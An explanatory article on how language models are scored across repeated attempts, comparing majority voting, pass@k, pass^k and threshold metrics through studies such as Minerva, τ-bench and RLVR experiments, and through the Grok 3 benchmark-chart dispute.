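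With PaLM-540B, voting raised the score from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA (algebra questions) and from 79.0% to 86.6% on SVAMP (word problems), but by only 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Weaker models gained less. Voting helps only when a model already gives the correct answer more often than any other. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, where PaLM gained almost 18 points. On a task of determining whether a coin is still heads up after several flips, UL2 scored 50.4% without voting and 50.5% with it, about what guessing would achieve.

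Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each response by the probability the model assigned to it. This made almost no difference on GSM8K (74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote), because the model gave right and wrong responses similar probabilities once these were adjusted for length. It is therefore hard to tell from a single response and its probability whether the answer is right. Agreement among responses is more informative, but the system has to make many attempts to measure it.

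### What Minerva found and what it chose

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) presented Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 27.6% of the problems with one run at temperature 0 and 43.4% with a majority vote over 256 attempts. At least one of the 256 attempts gave the correct answer on 84.5% of the problems.

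For about 41% of the problems, the correct answer appeared among the attempts but lost the vote. An evaluator who counts any success would say Minerva could solve five problems in six, but a user of the voting system would have received a correct answer to fewer than half, much like users of the Llama-3 models that Brown and colleagues studied.

Part of the gap consists of lucky answers, because one that turns up only once is enough for pass@256 but rarely wins a vote. The researchers looked at problems on which the vote failed and only one attempt had the correct answer, and estimated that the reasoning was wrong in 30% of these attempts. After correcting for this, they estimated that more than 68% of problems had a sound solution among the 256 attempts, which still leaves a gap of about 25 points. By comparison, they found faulty reasoning behind 8% of the correct answers from single runs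 at temperature 0, although the figure was 30% at the hardest level, where rare successes are probably most common. They gave lucky answers as one reason for reporting single attempts and votes as their main results.

Voting also improved results more than using a much larger model did. Minerva's largest version, with 540 billion parameters, solved 33.6% of the problems in a single run, about ten percentage points less than the 62-billion-parameter version solved with voting. Voting over 64 attempts raised the largest version's score to 50.3%.

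### Why the vote levels off

Minerva's voting score had reached 97% of its final level after 64 attempts on MATH and after 16 on GSM8K, while pass@k was still rising. Lewkowycz and colleagues attribute the continued rise in pass@k to each new attempt being another chance of a rare success. By their account, extra attempts in a vote only improve the estimate of which answer the model produces most often, and a modest sample is usually enough to identify that answer.

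As the number of attempts grows, the majority-voting score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the expected shortfall from this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

This gives the consensus standard an advantage over the any-success standard, which means little without a cap on the number of attempts. Whether the vote settles on the right answer as attempts increase still separates good models from bad ones, so we can ask whether a model "can" answer a question by voting without specifying how many attempts it gets.

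How fast the vote settles on a particular question depends on the lead of the most common answer. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and q that of its closest rival, with p larger than q. Score each attempt +1 if it gives the rival, −1 if it gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The correct answer fails to lead after n attempts only if the total is 0 or more. For any number s of at least 1, the probability of that is no greater than the average value of s raised to the power of the total, which is:

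(qs + p/s + 1 − p − q)^n

This expression is smallest when s = √(p/q), so:

chance that the rival ties or leads ≤ (1 − (√p − √q)²)^n

The same bound holds with the roles exchanged if the wrong answer is the more common one.

Consider two questions on which a model's success rate is 40%. On the first, six wrong answers have a probability of 10% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 45%, and the remaining 15% is spread over so many answers that they hardly ever repeat. If ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote is right is as follows:

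| Attempts in the vote | Scattered wrong answers | One wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 43% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 4% |

Both questions have a pass@10 of 99.4% and a pass^10 of about 0.01%. Majority voting settles quickly on the first question, where the correct answer leads by 30 points, and slowly on the second, where a wrong answer leads by only five. A small vote slightly improves accuracy on the second question, because it filters out the rare wrong answers before there are enough samples for the common one to win consistently.

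A defender of the any-success standard can object that it is absurd to score a model near zero on a question it answers correctly two times in five. This is a fair complaint about the score as a description of the model, and a user who took one random attempt would do better than one who took a majority vote of 1,000. But the user who took one attempt would still be wrong more often than right, and couldn't tell whether a given answer was right. Asking again wouldn't help, since the wrong answer would come back more often than the right one.

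Choosing the correct answer on such questions requires something besides frequency. One option is to weight each vote by a reward model's score. If the correct answer gets 40% of the votes with an average score of 0.6, and the common wrong answer gets 45% with an average score of 0.5, their weights are 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so the correct answer wins. Wu and colleagues argue that weighting raises the limit on accuracy as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Weighting can still lead to worse results on individual questions where the reward model scores a wrong answer higher.

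### When more votes lower the score

Extra votes help on some questions and hurt on others, so the score on a whole test can rise and then fall as votes are added. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to be sorted into four categories, such as supported or refuted by the evidence. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of attempts went from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model chose the right category 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote was almost certain to be wrong.

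Before the vote, the researchers also had a language model filter out answers it classified as wrong, but this didn't remove the problem. Accuracy on AVERITEC still rose and then fell, and on a set of high-school physics questions it fell and then rose.

They explain the pattern with a test of easy and hard questions, each with two possible answers. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time on the easy questions, which make up 60% of the test, and 40% of the time on the hard ones. A single attempt per question scores 67% on average. A vote over five attempts scores 71%, but a vote over 101 scores only 61%, and the score approaches 60% as more votes are added. Accuracy on the easy questions makes nearly all its gains within the first few votes, since 85% is far above one half. Accuracy on the hard questions falls slowly, because 40% is only a little below one half, and it keeps falling after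 the gains on the easy questions have run out.

When the score rises and then falls, the best number of attempts is approximately:

K ≈ 2 × ln[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here a is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the easy and hard ones. For the example it gives 5.2.

A voting score with few attempts therefore includes some luck on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. The hard questions in the example come out right 32% of the time with five votes, but only 2% of the time with 101. The larger vote is a better measure of what a model reliably settles on, even though it gives the lower score.

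### Combining the vote with a judge

A reward model can also choose the answer without a vote. In this method, called best-of-N, the system makes N attempts and submits the one the reward model scores highest. In *Best-of-Majority* (2025, accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference), Di, Ji and colleagues showed that best-of-N fails for a different reason than voting does. When the reward model is imperfect, more attempts can make the results worse, because a larger pool contains more unusual wrong answers and the reward model may score one of them too highly.

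One method discards every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold, then submits the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. The reward model probably saw few examples of rare answers in training, so its scores for them are the least reliable. The correct answer doesn't have to be the most common one, as long as its share reaches the threshold. In the theoretical version, the threshold is three-quarters of p, the model's success rate on the question, and the number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/p, apart from logarithmic factors. Users don't know p, so in practice they have to guess the threshold.

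Di and colleagues proved that no method using the same information can do better than the combined method in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The gains in their experiment were smaller than this proof suggests. They sampled 500 responses per question from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and let each method submit one answer. Best-of-N got 83.6% right, majority voting 86.4%, and the combined method between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. At the lowest threshold, it did slightly worse than majority voting.

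When the same system could submit ten different answers and get credit if any was right, every method scored about 90%. Under the plain vote, limiting this model to one answer therefore lowered its score on these questions by about four points. Minerva's gap was much larger, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Minerva got credit if any of its 256 attempts was correct. MATH-500 is also easy for this model, and on the harder AIME problems the vote did poorly no matter how many responses it counted.

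### The dispute over the Grok 3 chart

A voting score says something different from a single-attempt score, and putting the two side by side caused a public quarrel in February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just released Grok 3 and compared it with other companies' models on that year's AIME, which was only a week old. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives Grok 3's score as 93.3% and labels it cons@64, a vote over 64 attempts. For o3-mini-high, OpenAI's model o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, the comparison used a score from single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collected the figures:

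| Model | Single attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | no figure |

OpenAI's model scored higher than both Grok models on single attempts. Majority voting also reversed the order of xAI's models. Grok 3 gained 16 points and Grok 3 mini gained fewer than nine, perhaps because Grok 3's wrong answers varied more.

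Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called this completely wrong and replied, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, "We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published charts that mixed single-attempt and majority-vote scores. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI used majority voting for the weaker model, to show that o3-mini-high with one attempt could beat the older o1 with 64. That comparison put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's favored its own models.

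The 93.3% was a valid result. Grok 3 reached it without the answer key, so a user willing to pay for 64 attempts could have had the same score, and xAI stated the method in its announcement. But the comparison was unfair because it did not score every model the same way, either by majority vote or on single attempts.

Giving two models the same number of attempts may not make a comparison fair, because one may reason ten times as long as the other within a single attempt. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, Nathan Lambert noted that without more detail nobody could tell how much computation each model had used to get its score. Wu and colleagues compared models at equal amounts of computation and found that a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters beat the 34-billion-parameter version until the smaller model had used about 128 attempts per question.

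### What counts as one attempt

A few months after the dispute, in July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 together with Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents on the same question and returns one answer. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on that test without tools and 38.6% with them, while Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote the day after the launch that he couldn't tell whether xAI's published results were for Grok 4 or Grok 4 Heavy. The difference mattered to customers because, he reported, only the $300-a-month plan included Heavy.

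The practice is older than Grok. Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by taking a majority vote over 32 responses. Google's AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs for a competition problem and then filtered them. Chen, Davis and colleagues call such arrangements compound systems and evaluate each one as a whole.

If an attempt is one complete run of a system that ends in one scored result, then a run of Grok 4 Heavy is one attempt, and the system's average success rate is a pass@1. There is a good case for counting this way, because the user asks once and gets one answer, and the product has no answer key to help it choose. xAI describes Grok 3 as often considering several approaches and checking its own solution within a single response, and nobody counts those approaches as separate attempts. It would be odd to give full credit to a model that tries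 five methods one after another but not to a product that tries them in parallel.

The case against is that pass@1 can then hide how many attempts went into each answer. If xAI had wrapped Grok 3 in a program that made 64 attempts and returned the most common answer, and sold this as a new product, the product's pass@1 on the AIME would have been 93.3%, while the unchanged model's own pass@1 would still have been 77.3%. A developer could raise its scores every few months by adding internal attempts, and readers who took pass@1 as a measure of the model would mistake the extra computation per question for progress in training. *Best-of-Majority* already uses the name Pass@1 for the score of one answer chosen from 500.

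Internal voting also changes pass@k and pass^k. On the question with a 40% success rate and scattered wrong answers, the bare model's pass^8 is 0.07%, but a product that votes over 100 internal attempts has a pass^8 above 99%. On the question with one popular wrong answer, the bare model's pass@8 is 98%, but a product that votes over 1,000 internal attempts has a pass@8 of only about 30%. Voting pushes success rates towards 0 or 1, so the product is more consistently right or wrong than the model inside it.

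On balance, pass@1 is the right name for the score as long as the score is attributed to the product and not to the model. Grok 4 Heavy's score shows what a subscriber to the expensive plan will get, not how good the underlying model is. It can't be compared with a cheaper system's score unless the price of a run or the number of internal attempts is reported with it.

Launch tables don't always allow such a comparison. *The table was honest*, Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post on xAI's release of Grok 4.6 in August 2026, reports that xAI's table names a reasoning setting for its own models. For rival models, according to a footnote, the table uses the best result published by their developers or anyone else. This is generous to the rivals, which had the top score on seven of the ten tests. But one model's best published result may come from a single run and another's from a system that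 made many runs, a mismatch that started the quarrel over Grok 3.

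## The case for counting only tasks solved every time

The every-success standard, which underlies pass^k, credits a system with a capability only if every attempt succeeds. It suits work in which failed attempts can't simply be discarded. A mathematician can throw away 999 failed proofs, but an unsupervised AI agent that serves a shop's customers badly has already affected them. If it issues a wrong refund, the money has gone by the time anyone notices.

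Marc Brooker, an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on AI agents, makes the case in a January 2026 blog post, *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. His example is a twenty-sided die on which only a 20 counts as a success. Each roll succeeds 5% of the time, but the die's pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%, which would be an excellent score for an agent. Brooker objects that some value of k, usually a fairly low one, will make anything look good. People who get one good result in ten tries don't conclude that the product works. They also tend to need several steps in a row to go right, and he considers pass^k a much better metric for that. The die's pass^2 is 0.25%.

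Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no humans in the loop, where a program can keep trying until something passes. So a lack of supervision isn't by itself a reason to use pass^k. Pass^k suits work where a failure reaches a customer or changes a record before anything catches it.

### Eight customers with the same request

Customer service is work of this kind, and τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in June 2024, tests AI agents on it. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an item or cancel a flight. The agent has a written policy on matters such as refunds and change fees, and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. It has to find out what the customer wants, check what the policy allows and make the right changes. A program then compares the database with the state that correct handling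 would have produced, so an agent that cancels the wrong order fails even if it was polite. The customer's wording varies between attempts, but the request and the correct outcome stay the same.

GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks with one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If eight customers had made the same request, it would have served all eight correctly about one time in four, averaged over the requests. On the airline tasks, it succeeded only about 35% of the time even with one attempt. Yao and colleagues found that agents had trouble reasoning over the database, following the policies and handling several requests at once.

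If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. Its actual pass^8 was higher, which means it handled a sizeable group of tasks correctly nearly every time.

How much consistency matters depends on the consequences of failure. If every mishandled request costs the shop the same amount, the total cost depends only on pass@1. With a pass@1 of 61%, the agent fails 39 customers in 100 on average, whether its failures cluster on a few kinds of request or occur on all of them. But if they cluster, the shop can let the agent handle the requests it always gets right and send the rest to staff. Pass^k helps show whether this is possible. When a single failure spoils a whole job, the user needs to know the chance of an unbroken run of successes.

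A company can also supervise only the riskiest steps. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared agents' actions on τ-bench with successful reference runs. Each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the task set. Extra or missing lookups had much less effect, partly because the scoring checks the database, which lookups don't change. Fewer than one step in five changed the database, so the researchers had the agent ask the customer for confirmation only before those steps. Together with reminders and a tidier conversation history, this raised one Qwen model's score on airline tasks by 28% in relative terms.

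### How newer agents do

Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on one attempt at the older τ-bench tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The paper therefore introduces a harder set, τ-Banking, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents of a fictional financial company. A task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls on average.

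Two other tests use the same three attempts to compare the share of tasks solved at least once with the share solved every time. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on bookings and similar services, some involving several businesses at once. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) covers multi-stage data analyses and sorts its tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop.

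| Test and date | Model | k | One attempt | Any of k | All k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25.5% | – | 9.3% |
| τ-Banking, by May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | – | 20.6% |
| T1-Bench, June 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 3 | – | 61.3% | 41.1% |
| T1-Bench, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | – | 50.7% | 34.5% |
| T1-Bench, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3 | – | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| DMAIC-Bench ("go" tasks), October 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | – | 54.2% | 31.2% |

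Newer models have passed 50% on τ-Banking. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3% but doesn't report pass^k. The model's pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51.3%, depending on how its successes are spread over the tasks.

The T1-Bench scores probably understate what the agents can do. An attempt passes only if it includes every tool call in the reference solution, with the same parameters and outputs, so an agent that solves the customer's problem another way fails. A language model that judged the conversations gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, the highest of the 12, although Opus passed all three attempts on only about a third of the tasks. A Gemma 4 model simulated the customer, which may have favored agents from the same family.

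On DMAIC-Bench, consistency depends on the kind of decision. GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3 on the "stop" tasks, so it solved each one either in all three attempts or in none. On the 18 "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved two of them in all three attempts.

### Longer jobs

Brooker's remark about several steps in a row suggests that reliability should drop most on long tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou tested this in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks take a person up to five minutes, and the longest take two hours or more. Ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) attempted each task three times with each of two sets of surrounding software, producing 23,392 completed runs.

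With the simpler software, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Results on short tasks predicted results on long ones poorly. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar scores on the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%) but were 20 points apart on the longest (34.3% and 54.5%).

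The kind of work mattered too. On a scale that gives partial credit for completed subtasks, the average in software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document job of 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight tool calls. Their second set of software gave agents a notepad to record what they found. This lowered six models' scores on tasks longer than half an hour and made little difference to the other four.

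These findings concern task length and don't show what happens when an agent repeats a task. The researchers define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k plotted against task length, but the curves they present show pass@1. METR's time horizons, which give the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, also don't measure consistency across repeated attempts at a task.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, but eight of the ten models did better than predicted. The prediction treats a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved 0.758^4, or 33%, of the longer ones, but it solved only 22.2%. DeepSeek V3 solved 84.8% of the longer tasks, compared with a predicted 74%.

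### How large should k be?

Brooker's die also illustrates a problem with pass^k. If every roll except a 1 counts as a success, the die succeeds 95% of the time, but its pass^25 is 28% and its pass^100 is 0.6%. With any success rate below 100%, pass^k approaches zero as k grows, so anything that sometimes fails will score badly if k is large enough. Taken literally, the every-success standard would mean that human cashiers can't add up a bill, because they all sometimes make mistakes.

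| Success rate | Pass^3 | Pass^8 | Pass^100 | Pass^1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Evaluators mostly use a k of 3, 4 or 8, which is more lenient than "every time" sounds. An agent that gets one request in ten wrong still has a pass^3 of 73%, though it is almost certain to fail at least once in 100 requests.

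The best way to choose k is by how people will use the system. If a clinic's staff check an agent's appointments every evening, after about 20 bookings, then pass^20 estimates the chance that they find nothing to fix, provided the bookings are similar. For a company with 100,000 requests a month, pass^100,000 would be close to zero with any realistic agent, so it isn't useful. The company needs to know the failure rate and how much harm each failure does.

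A small test can't establish high reliability. An agent with a success rate of 69% has a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To rule out a success rate below 99.9% with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 2,995 successes in a row.

### Requiring most attempts to succeed

Evaluators can also relax the demand for perfection. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a set share τ of k attempts succeeds. With c successes in n recorded attempts, the estimate is:

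G-Pass@k at threshold τ = the average over tasks of Σ (from j = ⌈τk⌉ to k) C(c,j) × C(n−c,k−j) / C(n,k)

Here ⌈τk⌉ is τk rounded up to a whole number. Each term is the share of possible draws of k attempts that contain exactly j successes. At τ = 1, only the term for j = k is left, so the formula gives pass^k. When τ is barely above zero, a single success is enough, so it gives pass@k.

With a fixed threshold τ below 1, the score need not fall to zero as k grows. If a task has a 90% success rate and three-quarters of the attempts must succeed, the chance of meeting this requirement is 98% with 16 attempts and almost 100% with 100, whereas pass^16 is 19% and pass^100 is almost zero. As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches the share of tasks whose success rate is above τ, which is the height of the threshold curve at τ.

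Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each problem of LiveMathBench, their own collection of mathematics problems from competitions and exams, and set k to 16:

| Model | At least half succeed | At least three-quarters | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral Large | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

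DeepSeek R1's score fell 14 points between the loosest and the strictest requirement, and QwQ's fell 35. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than Mistral Large at the two lower thresholds but lower at the highest, so which model looks better can depend on the threshold.

The threshold needs a reason as much as k does. A shop that let its agent get one refund in four wrong would soon regret it. Costs can supply the reason. Suppose that giving a task to the agent gains B when it succeeds and loses L when it fails. With a success rate of p, this pays on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

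p > L / (B + L)

If a correct refund saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $95, the agent should handle only requests on which it succeeds more than 95% of the time. The threshold curve at 95% then shows what share of requests the company can hand over. When the losses from separate errors simply add up, this seems a better guide than pass^k at any k.

### Tasks that a correct agent can't pass

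Some failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Cuadron and colleagues found tasks in τ-bench whose official solutions break the rules the agent has to follow. In one retail task, the solution exchanges an item for the identical item, though the policy requires a different version. In one airline task, the solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the policy allows only after a change or cancellation that this customer doesn't want. Other tasks are ambiguous, such as one where a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file.

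If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all a fifth lower than they should be. Faults that affect only some attempts lower pass^k far more than the other two. An agent that has to guess between two credit cards is almost certain to guess wrong at least once in eight attempts. If the simulated customer ruins one conversation in 20, a perfect agent looks unreliable, with a pass@1 of 95% but a pass^8 of only 66%.

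Princeton researchers used τ-bench in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and flagged 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty. The most accurate agent scores 83.1% on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the other 26 tasks, while no agent scores above 58.8% on its page for all 50. GPT-4o's 2024 scores also come from the uncorrected tasks, so ambiguous requests may account for part of its fall from 61% to 25%.

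Other tests of agents have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited a sample of failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scoring program rejected acceptable work. In WorkBench, a set of office tasks, agents had to assign work to whoever had the fewest or most tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that they couldn't identify that person because the search tool showed them only five results at a time.

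The best reply to this objection is to repair the tests, as several teams have done. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified. Sierra's τ³-Bench, the 2026 edition of Yao and colleagues' test, includes fixes from Amazon's audits and from outside users such as Anthropic. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. When an instruction doesn't match its test, the repairers can either tell the agent what the test checks, which gives away part of the solution, or make the test accept any correct solution. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, they more often changed the test.

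Finding the faulty tasks is harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a task with no successes in many attempts as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on corrected τ-bench tasks, giving each of three models three attempts per task. No model solved four of the 50 airline tasks and five of the 114 retail tasks, which may be broken or merely hard. The check can't find ambiguous tasks or occasional faults in the simulated customer, because agents still succeed on some attempts. These faults lower pass^k most, so evaluators should read some of the failed conversations before publishing a low pass^k.

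### One task repeated and many different tasks

A real shop seldom gets the same request eight times in a row. If eight customers bring requests drawn at random from the test, the chance of serving all of them correctly is pass@1 to the power of eight. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, that is 2%, whereas pass^8 is 25%. Pass^k is never the lower of the two figures. If p is the chance of solving a given task, pass^k is the average of p^k across tasks, which is at least as large as the average p raised to the power k. So despite its reputation for strictness, pass^k overstates the chance of handling a varied series of requests without a mistake.

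Even small changes to a task can alter the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues translated the conversations, tools, policies and databases into five languages without changing the underlying tasks. The three models' average pass@1 fell from 62% in English to 45% in Thai, and the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Translation errors may explain some of the drop, but a company serving Thai speakers can't rely on a pass^3 measured in English.

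A defender of pass^k can argue that repeated success on the same task is a minimum requirement. An agent that can't exchange a pair of shoes correctly eight times under nearly identical conditions is unlikely to do better when the customers, products and wording change. Evaluators can also vary the test by making each attempt a different exchange, with a new customer and product, and requiring all of them to succeed. The success rate then applies to exchanges in general, and the formula for pass^k still holds as long as evaluators draw each case independently.

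## Whether a rare success shows ability or luck

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts. It counts as able to solve the problem under the any-success standard but not under the every-success standard. Which verdict is better depends partly on whether the success came from skill or luck. Philosophers were discussing such cases long before language models existed.

### Philosophical accounts of ability

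Anthony Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and can't do it again. Hitting the bull was possible for him, since he did it, but few people would say he had the ability. Kenny concluded that ability doesn't follow the same logic as possibility, because whatever happens is possible, but people sometimes do things by accident that they aren't able to do.

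Kenny's example counts against pass@k as a measure of ability. If the player hits the bull on 0.5% of his throws, his pass@1,000 is 99%. But the example doesn't show how often a player has to hit the bull to have the ability, and good players miss it too.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, holds that an ability requires success in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations, which for an action are roughly those in which the person intends to do it. She rejects two older theories. One, which goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, is that people are able to do something if they would do it when they chose to. The other, which she calls possibilism, treats ability as a restricted kind of possibility, so a single suitable situation in which the person succeeds is enough.

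Possibilism corresponds to the any-success standard. Under it, the darts player has the ability to hit the bull. Jaster's own theory corresponds to the threshold curve, which shows the share of tasks on which a model's success rate reaches a given level. What counts as a sufficient proportion depends on the context. A basketball player who makes 40% of her three-point shots is an excellent shooter, but an airline would not employ a pilot who landed safely only 99% of the time.

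Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this kind of analysis to language models. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". To test this, evaluators must first choose questions that require the capability and decide what counts as success. The capability of adding two-digit numbers, for example, covers thousands of sums. A model that gets 100 different sums right in one attempt each probably has it, but a model that gets a single sum right in some of 100 attempts doesn't. Requiring reliable success suggests using pass^k or a high threshold on the curve.

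They also point out that people may be able to do something with a model that the model can't do by itself, as when an inexperienced programmer uses one to create malware. This distinction removes some of the disagreement between the standards. If a model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts, a user with a proof checker and money for 1,000 attempts can get a proof, whether or not the model itself has the ability to prove it.

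None of these accounts gives a number for "sufficient" or "reliably", but *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of models that learn to reason, does. It treats a model as incapable of a task if its success rate is below about 2.3%, and it requires a higher rate before counting the model as capable, to exclude lucky guesses. A model with a 2.3% success rate has a 5% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the limit is roughly the lowest rate that 128 attempts can be expected to detect, which is a good reason for a laboratory to choose it but has little to do with what ability is.

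### How often guesses succeed

A darts player can hit the bull by accident because the bull takes up a noticeable share of the board. For a test question, the equivalent of that share is the chance that a random guess is right. If there are m equally likely answers, k independent guesses include the correct one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 64 guesses | 256 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
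|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3% | 89% | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

An AIME question has 1,000 possible answers, and the test has two papers of 15 questions each year. A program that guesses at random can expect to answer about two of the 30 questions correctly at least once with 64 attempts per question, and about 19 with 1,000 attempts.

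The number of successes is more informative than whether there was one. With 1,024 attempts at a question, a random guesser has a 64% chance of at least one success but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. So a model that is right five times in 1,024 probably isn't guessing at random, even though its success rate is only 0.5%. But it might still be guessing from a narrowed set of answers. A model that has ruled out odd numbers and anything above 200, for example, has only about 100 answers left and will be right about ten times in 1,024.

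A model has practically no chance of guessing a correct computer program or formal proof, because there are too many possible texts. One machine-checked proof of a hard theorem therefore can't be a fluke of the kind Kenny describes, even if the model never finds another. A rare correct numerical answer needs closer inspection, because the answer alone doesn't show how the model got it.

### The finding that base models catch up

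Guessing became important in a dispute about how models learn to reason. Developers start with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to reason or follow instructions. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful responses more likely.

In GRPO, the most common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then a score called the advantage:

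A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4.

RLVR clearly raises pass@1. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR, using six sets of mathematics problems. The base and trained models got the same prompts, without worked examples, and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem. The team ran similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics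 problems with pictures, starting from models already trained to follow instructions.

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but ended up behind it.

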